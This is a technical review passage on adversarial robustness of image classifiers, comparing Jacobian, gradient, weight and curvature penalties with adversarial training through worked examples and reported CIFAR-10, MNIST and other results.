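Roth and colleagues trained a 7-layer convolutional network and WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, on CIFAR-10. They chose each radius as the smallest at which the attack fooled the ordinary network on almost every image, which gave 1.75 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. They then tuned the penalties until clean accuracy roughly matched that of adversarial training:

| Training | 7-layer network | WRN-28-10 |
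|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Spectral norm of J at each input | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.9% | |
| ∞-to-2 norm of J at each input | 83.0% | |
| Spectral norms of the weights | 81.5% | |

When clean accuracy was matched, the spectral penalty on J and ℓ2 adversarial training were equally robust across the whole range of attack sizes, on both networks. The same was true of ℓ∞ adversarial training and its corresponding penalty, although that penalty uses the ∞-to-2 norm, for which the power method has no guarantee. Results were similar on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Training networks on mixtures of the two objectives showed that one could smoothly replace the other.

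They also computed all the singular values of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer, rather than of the logits, at 200 random test images and at attacked versions of them. Adversarial training and the penalty on J both shrank the singular values considerably. The penalty on the weights left them almost the same as after ordinary training.

Two details weaken the case for a purely local penalty. One is that Roth and colleagues describe computing their penalty either from Jv or from the squared change in the logits between x and x + εv, with v found by the power method. They found the second form slightly more stable, and their listed settings for the penalty include ε = 1.75, which is also the attack radius. If they used the second form at that radius, the penalty evaluates the network at perturbed inputs, much as adversarial training does, so it is less surprising that the two methods gave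 similar results. The other is that all the attacks were PGD, mostly with ten steps, so the results cannot rule out gradient masking.

A later comparison was less favourable to the spectral penalty. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* tested several Jacobian penalties on WRN-16-10, a shallower version of the same network, using two steps of ℓ∞ PGD at a radius of 2/255. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, robust accuracy was 20.2% without a penalty, 20.0% with the spectral penalty and 23.4% with the TwINEst penalty. On CIFAR-100, the TwINEst penalty raised robust accuracy from 11.7% to 14.5%. These spectral penalties were probably much weaker than Roth and colleagues'. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.7% with the spectral penalty and 75.5% without, whereas theirs lowered it by nine percentage points on the 7-layer network.

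The theorem motivated the TwINEst penalty but does not explain its gains, because it relates the penalized norm to ℓ1 attacks and the tests used ℓ∞ attacks. The paper calls this norm the 2-to-∞ norm because it arranges the Jacobian with inputs as rows. It is the 1-to-2 norm in the table above, which measures the largest effect of any single input coordinate. The tests also used a weak attack, two steps at 2/255, and even then the network misclassified most attacked images.

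### Why penalising the weights did little

The weight penalty in these experiments came from Yoshida and Miyato, who penalised the squared spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix. The product of these norms bounds the spectral norm of J at every input, because ReLU never lengthens a vector.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the first layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 1, and the second multiplies them by 1 and 10. The product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together multiply every vector by 10. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* notes more generally that the bound is exact only when the dominant directions of successive layers align, which they generally don't. Penalizing the layers' norms therefore restricts the network more than robustness requires.

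The bound also covers the whole input space. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal classifier as nearly flat around the data, with sharp transitions in the empty space between classes. A global penalty discourages those transitions, while a penalty on J at the training inputs barely affects them. Using ten power-method iterations per update instead of one for the weight penalty made no difference, so poor estimates of the layer norms were not the problem.

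Batch normalisation may have contributed. It rescales each unit's output to a fixed spread, so shrinking the weights of the preceding layer lowers the penalty without changing the function the network computes. Roth and colleagues used it in their 7-layer network but do not discuss this possibility.

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives another explanation, for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, that training can lower the global penalty just by rescaling the logits. But rescaling can also lower the spectral norm of J, so it cannot explain why the local penalty did better. Global penalties can still help, since *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) found that one based on the layers complemented adversarial training.

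### Can one backward pass find the worst direction?

An input gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, while the power method usually needs several rounds to approach the dominant singular vector. Roth and colleagues argue that this is why gradient penalties and FGSM training protect poorly against multi-step attacks.

The dominant singular vector gives the largest ℓ2 change in the logits, but it is not necessarily the worst perturbation for the prediction, as the argument requires it to be. In the three-class example with class 1 correct, the input gradient is (−0.2, 0), so a single pass finds the dominant direction exactly. A step in that direction reaches the decision boundary after 1.44 units, but the boundary with class 2 is only 1.29 units away, in the direction (−2, 1).

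One backward pass also finds that direction if it starts from the right logits. With u = (−1, 1, 0), which lowers the logit of class 1 and raises that of class 2, Jᵀu is exactly (−2, 1). Further rounds of the power method would turn this vector back towards the first coordinate. The ordinary gradient does not include a choice of which wrong class to target here. With two classes there is only one wrong class, and inside a linear region extra steps gain nothing over one full-sized step along the gradient.

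Extra steps do help when curvature or kinks make the Jacobian change within the ball, but the power method on a fixed matrix doesn't account for such changes. Roth and colleagues found that multi-step perturbations align with the dominant singular vectors of trained networks, but they compared these with random perturbations and a random network, not with one-step gradients. One-step gradients also tend to align with the dominant directions, because Jᵀ stretches those most. A gradient penalty also reached 30% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that one pass is too few.

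They expected Frobenius penalties to do worse than spectral ones too, but described the Frobenius norm as the sum of all the singular values, which is the nuclear norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it gives more weight to large singular values. In the example, the singular values are 2 and 1.41, so the nuclear norm is 3.41 and the Frobenius norm is 2.45. Both are upper bounds on the spectral norm, so the error does not invalidate their argument, but the experiments give it little support. On TinyImageNet, robust accuracy was 20.7% with a Frobenius penalty and 20.0% with a spectral one, a difference within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, Jakubovitz and Giryes found their Frobenius penalty slightly more robust to DeepFool than adversarial training.

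### Directions without input gradients

The Householder method of August 2026 finds sensitive directions with algebra instead of a search. ReLU of a vector z is the average of z and |z|. Since |z| is a reflection of z, ReLU(z) = z − w(w·z) for a suitable unit vector w. Substituting this at every layer turns the network into a product of its weight matrices, with an extra factor of I − wwᵀ for each ReLU layer.

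For each ReLU layer, the method subtracts the values before ReLU from the values after it and passes the difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. This gives a vector of logit changes. During training, the method adds a random multiple of that vector to the logits and penalizes any deviation from the network's own prediction. Neither step differentiates with respect to the input.

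Much of the attacks' success depends on the matching input directions. On an MNIST network, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.0% of images at a radius of 10% of the input's ℓ2 norm. Removing the perturbations' components along seven of these directions, in a 784-dimensional input space, lowered the success rate to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.4%.

An epoch of training took as long as one with about 2.8 PGD steps, and 8.7 times less than one with 40. Accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows, with the radius given as a share of the input's ℓ2 norm:

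| Radius | Ordinary | Householder | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| 2% | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 7.5% | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 15% | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

The match with 40-step training up to a radius of 1.2% is weak evidence for the Householder method, because the ordinary network is only six test images in 10,000 behind at that radius. At the larger radius of 7.5%, which was used for training, the Householder method achieves, without any search, about four fifths of the gain from 40-step training. It does much worse under ℓ∞ attacks, with 12.6% accuracy at a radius of 0.15, compared with 47.8% for 40-step training. All of these results are for MNIST.

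The expansion also differs from the Jacobian, because it reproduces ReLU's output at the current input but not its derivative if two or more units in a layer are off. For z = (1, −1, −1), w is (0, 1, 1)/√2, and the formula correctly gives (1, 0, 0). If z changes to (1, −0.9, −1.1) while w stays fixed, ReLU still gives (1, 0, 0), but the formula gives (1, 0.1, −0.1). The method can therefore penalise sensitivity that the network does not have, and its directions may differ from those the power method would find.

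## How the choice of perturbation norm changes the penalty

To first order, an adversary limited to ℓp perturbations of radius ε raises the loss by ε times the ℓq norm of the input gradient, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The perturbation norm therefore decides which gradients count as steep. Here are the penalties, divided by ε, for two gradients with the same Euclidean length:

| Perturbation norm | Gradient norm | (5, 0) | (3, −4) |
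|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 5 | 7 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 5 | 5 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 5 | 4 |

An ℓ∞ adversary moves every coordinate at once, so it does less damage when only a few coordinates have large derivatives. Spreading the slope evenly over many coordinates reduces the damage from an ℓ1 adversary, which concentrates its whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest derivative.

The norms also affect training differently. Shrinking a nonzero coordinate by 0.1 lowers the ℓ1 norm by 0.1, however small the coordinate is, so an ℓ1 penalty can push small coordinates all the way to zero. The ℓ2 norm depends much less on small coordinates, and changing (5, 0.1) to (5, 0) lowers it by only about 0.001. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest coordinate, so when two coordinates tie for largest, both must shrink to lower it.

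### Equal radii and matched radii

Helland and VanHoudnos conclude that the ℓ∞ adversary has the strongest smoothing effect. This is right at equal radii, because the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball, which contains the ℓ1 ball. But the same radius allows changes of very different sizes under different norms. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets every value move by eight brightness levels. An ℓ2 perturbation of the same radius, spread evenly, moves each value by about a seventh of one level.

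Simon-Gabriel and colleagues match the radii instead. If each of d coordinates changes by ε∞, the ℓp norm of the perturbation is ε∞·d^(1/p), so they set

εₚ = ε∞ · d^(1/p)

On CIFAR-10, the formula converts an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 into an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, close to the 1.75 that Roth and colleagues used.

At matched radii the order of the penalties reverses. Since 1/p + 1/q = 1, the penalty becomes

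εₚ·‖g‖q = ε∞ · d · (average of |gᵢ|^q)^(1/q)

The last factor is the average magnitude of the coordinates for ℓ∞ perturbations, their root mean square for ℓ2, and the largest magnitude for ℓ1. The average never exceeds the root mean square, which never exceeds the largest, and all three agree only if every coordinate has the same magnitude. Suppose 48 of the 3,072 coordinates equal 1 and the rest are zero. With ε∞ as the unit, the penalties are:

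| Perturbation norm | Penalty at equal radii | Matched radius | Penalty at matched radii | Matched, with all 3,072 coordinates equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 48 | 1 | 48 | 3,072 |
| ℓ2 | 6.9 | 55.4 | 384 | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 3,072 |

The ℓ∞ penalty is the strongest of the three at equal radii. At matched radii, it is the weakest if the gradient is sparse and about as strong as the others if the gradient is dense, with entries of similar magnitude.

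For ℓ1, the matched radius is too large for real images. With ε∞ = 8/255 it is about 96, and to first order the adversary would apply all of it to one input value, which cannot change by more than 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also defend their rule by arguing that it keeps the ℓ2 length of the worst perturbation the same under every norm. This holds for p ≥ 2 but not for ℓ1, where the worst perturbation changes a single coordinate. Such a perturbation has the same size in every norm, so its ℓ2 length is √d times too large. Matching the lengths would require giving ℓ1 the same radius as ℓ2, and the ℓ1 penalty could then never exceed the ℓ2 penalty.

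### Vulnerability and image size

When attack radii are matched across ℓp norms, the penalty is roughly ε∞·d times the size of a typical gradient coordinate, where d is the input dimension. A network can stay equally robust as d grows only if that size shrinks as fast as 1/d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in a freshly initialised network it shrinks only as 1/√d, so the first-order rise in the loss grows as √d, whichever ℓp norm limits the attack.

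In a single linear unit, standard initialisation gives each of the d weights a variance of 1/d, so that the spread of the output does not depend on the number of inputs. A typical weight then has magnitude 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack can shift every input by ε∞, so it can change the output by about d · ε∞/√d = ε∞√d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that this change would grow in proportion to d, because they held the size of the weights fixed.

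For a deep ReLU network the proof counts paths:

1. The derivative of a logit with respect to an input coordinate is a sum over all active paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights.
2. The weights are random with mean zero, and those of different layers are independent. The products for different paths are therefore uncorrelated, and the expected square of the sum is the sum of the expected squares.
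3. Each weight has variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, and ReLU switches off half the units. Each unit on a path thus contributes a factor of 1/(number of its inputs).
4. With d inputs and one hidden layer of h units, there are h paths, each contributing 1/(d·h). The total is 1/d. In deeper networks the widths of the hidden layers cancel in the same way.

The result covers fully connected and convolutional networks, but not residual connections. Average pooling is an exception because it multiplies each of its a inputs by 1/a, which is smaller than the typical random weight of about 1/√a. On CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks with strided layers or max pooling, but less robust than the theory predicted.

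The assumptions about random weights don't hold after training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. The largest images have 64 times as many input values (d), so the theory predicts gradients with eight times the ℓ1 norm. After ordinary training and after weak PGD training, the norm grew in proportion to √d, while clean accuracy stayed the same. With stronger PGD training, the growth weakened and eventually disappeared.

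Copied pixels add no information, and a network that first averaged the copies would be no more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks than a network for the original images. The extra vulnerability therefore comes from the networks, not the data. PGD training gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every image size, as if the networks had learned to shrink the images first.

Even without regularisation, the gradient norms on training images fell during training and stopped depending on image size, but on test images they rose and continued to scale with √d. This is a problem for any method that penalises gradients only at the training inputs.

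### The CIFAR-10 comparison

In a separate experiment, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained copies of one six-layer convolutional network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, using several methods at many strengths:

- penalties on the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the input gradient
- training on an equal mix of clean images and one-step ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks
- training with seven-step PGD
- the cross-Lipschitz penalty

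They then measured the average gradient norm, the clean accuracy, and the share of images whose predicted class a PGD attack could change.

Each gradient penalty closely matched its one-step counterpart. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 curves also almost coincided once the radii were rescaled by the d^(1/p) rule. For every method, the share of changed predictions depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm. PGD training achieved the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as the one-step methods and the gradient penalties, while the cross-Lipschitz penalty did worse at high strengths. The results were much the same with an ℓ2 limit on the attack.

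Simon-Gabriel and colleagues were surprised that the norm of the penalty hardly mattered. They attribute this to the gradient's coordinates behaving like uncorrelated random numbers with equal variance, which makes the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms nearly proportional. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, for example, their average magnitude is 0.80 times their root mean square, so the two matched penalties differ by only 20%. The measured norms lay almost exactly on a straight line, with the same slope for every training method. Since a sparser gradient has a lower ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2 norm, the shared slope also means that the ℓ1 penalty made the gradients smaller without making them noticeably sparser.

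The attack radius was only 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 brightness levels, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. The first-order approximation is most likely to hold at such a small radius, so the agreement between methods is little evidence that they would agree at larger ones. There were signs that the approximation was failing even at a radius of 0.08% on the enlarged images, where the gradient at the clean image was on average only half as large as the gradients around it.

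### Robustness to other norms

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took their results to suggest that protecting against one norm also protects against others. They tested ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks but not ℓ1 attacks, for which the theory gives more reason to worry. Compare two possible gradients for a CIFAR-10 image:

| | 3,072 coordinates of 0.01 | 10 coordinates of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm (ℓ∞ attacks) | 30.7 | 10 |
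| ℓ2 norm (ℓ2 attacks) | 0.55 | 3.2 |
| ℓ∞ norm (ℓ1 attacks) | 0.01 | 1 |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours the gradient on the right, which is a hundred times worse under an ℓ1 attack.

Later experiments found that robustness to one type of perturbation often fails to carry over to another. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that it can even reduce robustness to the other type. Training against elastic deformations, which bend an image, transferred especially poorly. According to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh found that training for ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST interfered with robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

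*Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) found that, at the radii it used, none of the ℓ1 adversarial examples lay inside the ℓ∞ ball and none of the ℓ∞ examples lay inside the ℓ1 ball. A network can therefore resist every perturbation in one ball and still fail against typical attacks from the other.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) found very low ℓ1 robustness in models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. But one epoch of fine-tuning raised the ℓ1 robust accuracy of one of these models, a vision transformer, to 33.9%, higher than a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks reached after the same fine-tuning. The ℓ∞ model had evidently learned features that were also useful against ℓ1 attacks, even though its first-order penalty did not discourage large gradients in a few coordinates.

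These results do not directly contradict the CIFAR-10 comparison, because they involve ℓ1 attacks, other kinds of perturbation or larger radii. They do show that the norm can matter. How well robustness transfers also depends on the radii, so the 2019 transfer study recommends testing a wide range of them.

### Exact zeros under ℓ∞ training

For linear models, the input gradient is a multiple of the weights, so a sparse gradient means sparse weights. Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, worked out when ℓ∞ training sets a weight to exactly zero. They studied generalised linear models, which include linear, logistic and Poisson regression. The loss in these models depends on the input only through the score w·x, and for a small radius the training objective is

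clean loss + ε · ‖w‖₁ · (average of |L′|)

where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score.

When the perturbation radius ε shrinks as the number of examples n grows, its effect depends on the rate. If ε shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimates behave like those of ordinary training in the limit. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias from the penalty becomes much larger than the sampling error. The limiting distribution gives weights whose true value is zero a positive probability of being estimated as exactly zero only if ε shrinks at the rate 1/√n.

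Linear regression shows where this rate comes from. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normals, the noise has standard deviation σ, the loss is half the squared residual, and the radius is ε = η/√n. At a weight of zero, sampling error gives the clean loss a random slope of about σZ/√n, where Z is a standard normal variable. The penalty adds an opposing slope of ε times the average absolute residual, or 0.80·ησ/√n. The weight stays at zero whenever |Z| is at most 0.80·η, which happens 57% of the time when η = 1, whatever the noise level.

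ℓ∞ training is also an unreliable way to select variables. In one of Xie and Huo's simulations, seven of ten true weights are zero. At η = 1, all seven estimates would be zero only about 2% of the time in the limit. A larger η makes this more likely but shrinks the nonzero weights more. Xie and Huo proved that no choice of η or of the shrinking rate makes the probability of selecting exactly the right variables approach one.

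Their remedy is to train twice. An ordinary fit first gives a rough estimate of each weight, and the adversary may then perturb each input coordinate by ε divided by the size of its estimate. Coordinates that seem irrelevant face large perturbations, which drives their weights to zero. This version does find the right variables in the limit. It also had the lowest estimation error in the largest samples:

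| Training | Linear regression, n = 1,000 | Logistic regression, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 1/√n | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 1/n | 0.030 | 0.082 |
| Adaptive | 0.025 | 0.014 |

Xie and Huo describe 1/√n as the best rate for ordinary ℓ∞ training in general. In the linear regression, however, the much smaller radius of 1/n gave a lower error at every sample size they tried, so getting exact zeros can mean a higher error.

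Perturbations with p strictly between 1 and ∞ do not produce exact zeros, because the dual norm has no corner where a single coordinate reaches zero. For weights (1, t), the ℓ1 norm, which is dual to ℓ∞, is 1 + |t| and has a corner at t = 0. The ℓ2 norm, which is its own dual, is √(1 + t²) and has zero slope at t = 0, so a small change in t leaves it unchanged to first order.

The same corner makes optimisation harder. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) examined how the worst perturbation moves as the weights change. If the weights of a linear classifier go from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01), the second coordinate of the worst ℓ∞ perturbation jumps by 2ε, the full width of its range, while the worst ℓ2 perturbation moves by only 0.02ε. The gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights can therefore jump under ℓ∞ wherever a weight changes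 sign, but under ℓ2 it varies smoothly except where all the weights are zero.

### Penalties beyond ℓp norms

A ball forbids large perturbations and charges nothing for small ones. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, replaced it with a general cost h(δ) that the adversary pays for each perturbation. To first order, the adversary then gains

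h\*(g) = max over δ of { g·δ − h(δ) }

This function is the Fenchel conjugate of h. If h is convex, taking the conjugate twice gives back h, so one can start from a desired convex gradient penalty and work out which adversary produces it. A ball is the special case where h is zero inside and infinite outside, and its conjugate is ε times the dual norm. Gong and colleagues give four pairs:

| Cost to the adversary | Gradient penalty |
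|---|---|
| Free up to ε in every coordinate, forbidden beyond | ε·‖g‖₁ |
| Free up to an ℓ2 length of ε in every patch of the image, forbidden beyond | ε times the sum of the patches' ℓ2 gradient norms |
| Free up to ε₁ in every coordinate, then (excess)²/(4ε₂) | ε₁·‖g‖₁ + ε₂·‖g‖₂² |
| Σ (δᵢ/Wᵢ)²/(4ε), with a weight Wᵢ for each coordinate | ε·Σ (Wᵢgᵢ)² |

The patch penalty favours gradients that vanish on whole patches instead of on scattered pixels. Statisticians call the third penalty the elastic net. For g = (3, −4), ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01, the adversary chooses δ = (0.16, −0.18). This raises the loss by 1.2, and subtracting 0.25 for exceeding the free range leaves a net gain of 0.95. This equals the elastic net penalty, 0.1·7 + 0.01·25.

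With all weights Wᵢ equal to 1, the last row gives the squared ℓ2 penalty of double backpropagation. Double backpropagation therefore corresponds to an adversary that is penalized for the squared distance it moves an input. Its perturbation is δ = 2εg, so it moves inputs further where the loss is steeper. An adversary with a fixed ℓ2 radius would produce the norm itself instead of its square.

Gong and colleagues wanted readable gradient maps, which show the pixels that influence a prediction. They also used the duality to align these maps with records of where experts look. When they relate the loss gradient to the gradient of p(y), they multiply by p(y), but for cross-entropy they should divide by it. The difference is negligible when p(y) is close to 1, which they assume when they apply the result.

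### Sharing the budget across inputs

Adversarial training gives every training input the same radius. The shared budget that Stefansson and colleagues studied for linear regression also makes sense for other losses, and the adversary then spends more of it where the loss is steepest. If input i moves by a distance dᵢ, a budget of order s requires

(average of dᵢ^s)^(1/s) ≤ ε

Such a budget limits the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one distribution must move to become another. When s = ∞, the budget restricts each perturbed input to the usual ball around the original.

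Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, showed that for small ε the worst average loss is approximately

clean loss + ε · (average of ‖gᵢ‖\*^t)^(1/t), with 1/s + 1/t = 1

There are now two dual pairs. One converts the perturbation norm into a gradient norm at each input, and the other converts the budget into a way of averaging those norms over the dataset. Take two inputs whose gradient norms are 0 and 2:

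| Budget | Distances moved | Average rise in loss | Gradient norms combine as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around each input (s = ∞) | ε and ε | 1·ε | mean |
| Order 2 | 0 and 1.41ε | 1.41·ε | root mean square |
| Order 1 | 0 and 2ε | 2·ε | maximum |

Suppose the loss is steep at one input and flat at another. If each input has its own perturbation ball of the same size, half the total perturbation goes to the flat input, where it has no effect. A shared budget lets the adversary use that half on the steep input instead, so the penalty is higher whenever the gradient norms are unequal. Flattening the loss at the few steepest inputs therefore reduces the order-2 penalty more than it reduces the mean gradient norm.

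The order-2 budget also corresponds to double backpropagation, because a limit on the mean squared distance leads to the same trade-offs as a fixed penalty per unit of squared distance. A network that is a stationary point of the clean loss plus ε times the root mean square R is also a stationary point of the clean loss plus ε/(2R) times the mean square.

An order-1 Wasserstein budget is the harshest because moving 1% of the data by 100ε uses no more of it than moving all the data by ε. The adversary can therefore search far from the data for places where the loss is steep. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) treats order 1 as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant of the loss and order 2 as a gradient penalty. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, Gao and colleagues proved that the order-1 penalty is exactly ε‖w‖\* at any radius. For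 ℓ∞ perturbations, this penalty is the ℓ1 weight decay that Goodfellow and colleagues found too pessimistic.

The approximation for the other orders assumes that the loss is differentiable in the input and that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. ReLU networks do not strictly meet this condition because they have kinks, where the gradient can jump.

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, studied how the lowest achievable worst-case loss changes when the weights can adapt to the adversary. For orders strictly between 1 and ∞, they found that it rises at the same rate as in Gao and colleagues' formula, with the gradients taken at weights that minimise the clean loss. Adapting the weights makes only a second-order difference, because the clean loss is flat at its minimum and the weights shift only slightly.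 If several settings of the weights minimise the clean loss, the formula uses the one with the smallest gradient penalty.

The choice of norm also affects how the weights shrink. In one example, a linear regression has uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, a root mean squared residual of 1 and weights of (3, −0.2) under ordinary training. With an order-2 budget of ε = 0.1, ℓ∞ perturbations move both weights 0.1 towards zero, to about (2.9, −0.1), which halves the smaller one. ℓ2 perturbations instead shrink both weights by 3.3%, to about (2.90, −0.193).

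Bartl and colleagues propose the rate of increase as a measure of a neural network's robustness that depends on neither the architecture nor the attack algorithm. But because it is a derivative at radius zero, two networks with the same value can differ greatly in robustness at a radius of 8/255.

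## Curvature and the failure of the first-order split

A gradient penalty can be zero at an input where the adversarial loss is large. Suppose a two-class classifier has a single input t, and its logit margin near a training example at t = 0 is 3 − 100t². At the example, the correct class has a probability of 95% and the clean loss is 0.05. The margin peaks there, so the slope of the loss is zero. But moving t by 0.2 in either direction lowers the margin to −1, which changes the prediction and raises the loss to 1.31.

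A gradient penalty does not discourage this shape. FGSM misses it too, because the sign of a zero slope is zero, so the attack never leaves the example. PGD with a random start finds it, since the slope is nonzero everywhere else. Even the second derivative at t = 0 predicts a rise of only 0.19, less than a sixth of the true 1.26, because the curvature of the loss there contains the same factor of 1 − p(y) that makes gradients small at confident predictions.

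### The linearity gap

The linearity gap γ, which bounds the error of the first-order split, is the largest difference between the loss and its tangent at x within the ball. In the example, the tangent is flat, so γ equals the full rise in the loss, 1.26.

If every eigenvalue of the Hessian has magnitude at most ν throughout the ball, then γ is at most ν/2 times the squared ℓ2 length of the longest perturbation. For an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, this bound is νε²/2. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius are √n times further from the center, where n is the number of input values, so the bound becomes νnε²/2. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 8/255, the bound is 0.0005ν for the ℓ2 ball and 1.5ν for the ℓ∞ ball, so curvature that is negligible under the ℓ2 norm can be decisive under the ℓ∞ norm.

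The table below shows five ways in which the loss might change along the worst direction, with a radius of 0.2:

| Change in loss after a step of length s | Largest rise up to s = 0.2 | Gradient penalty | Linearity gap | Rise at s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5s | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5s + 12.5s² | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 25s² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10s − 25s² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10s − 50s² | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

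Adversarial training with an exact attack penalises the first four losses equally, because an attacker can raise each by the same amount. The gradient penalty ranges from 0 to 2 across the same four because it depends only on the slope at the start. Adversarial training penalises slope and upward curvature together, and downward curvature offsets some of the slope's contribution. In the last row, the loss rises by 0.5 halfway through the step and then returns to its starting value, so an attack that checks only the end of the step misses the increase.

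### Curvature and the distance to an error

How much does curvature matter for robustness if the slope stays the same? Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, answered this for a loss that is quadratic around x. Let c be the loss slack, the amount by which the loss can rise before the prediction changes, and let ν now be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at x. A step of ℓ2 length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖₂·r + νr²/2. Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a distance within which no perturbation can succeed:

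r = (‖g‖₂/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

With a slack of 1, the guaranteed distances are:

| Curvature ν | Gradient norm 1 | Gradient norm 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | unlimited |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

At a curvature of 12, removing the slope adds less than 0.1 to the guaranteed distance, while removing the curvature triples it. A gradient penalty can therefore do little to increase the guaranteed distance once the loss is strongly curved.

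Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error by stepping along the Hessian's top eigenvector. This bound replaces the gradient norm in the lower bound with the slope along that eigenvector, so the two bounds coincide when the gradient points along the eigenvector. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two directions (ignoring sign) was 0.43 after ordinary training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. With a cosine of 0.43, a gradient norm of 1 and a curvature of 4, the nearest error lies at a distance between 0.5 and 0.61. Both bounds hold for the quadratic approximation, and the opening example shows how far a real loss can depart from it.

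In one experiment on how adversarial examples affect curvature, a ResNet-18 was trained normally and then for 20 more epochs on DeepFool examples. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, estimated at 100 test images, dropped sharply after the extra training, and the gradient's average cosine with the top eigenvector rose to 0.90.

The fine-tuned network's loss was nearly linear, so a one-step attack on it was almost as strong as a twenty-step attack. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under 20 steps of PGD. The original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM but only 0.2% under the same PGD attack.

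This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, though the two seem to conflict. A linear loss with a steep slope is vulnerable, and a loss that has the same slope but curves upward is more vulnerable.

### CURE, a penalty on curvature

Lower curvature might cause robustness or merely accompany it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by penalising curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds a multiple of this term to the clean loss:

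‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

Here z is the sign vector of the input gradient, rescaled to ℓ2 length one, and h is a short distance. The term is zero when the gradient is the same at both points. It approximates h² times the squared length of Hz, the Hessian multiplied by z. Averaging that squared length over normally distributed random directions would give the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian, but this takes many backward passes. One direction works nearly as well because only a few eigenvalues are large and the gradient tends to point along their eigenvectors.

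The distance h also sets the scale at which the penalty measures curvature. The paper gives h = 1.5 with pixel values from 0 to 255, which would move each value by only 0.03 levels. If the pixel values were instead scaled from 0 to 1, the same h would move each value by the equivalent of about 7 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, close to the attack radius. The 0 to 1 scale fits better with the stated aim of measuring how the gradient varies over a neighbourhood, not at a point.

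Starting from ordinary networks, they trained with CURE for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and attacked the results with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255:

| Network and accuracy | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| WRN-28-10, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
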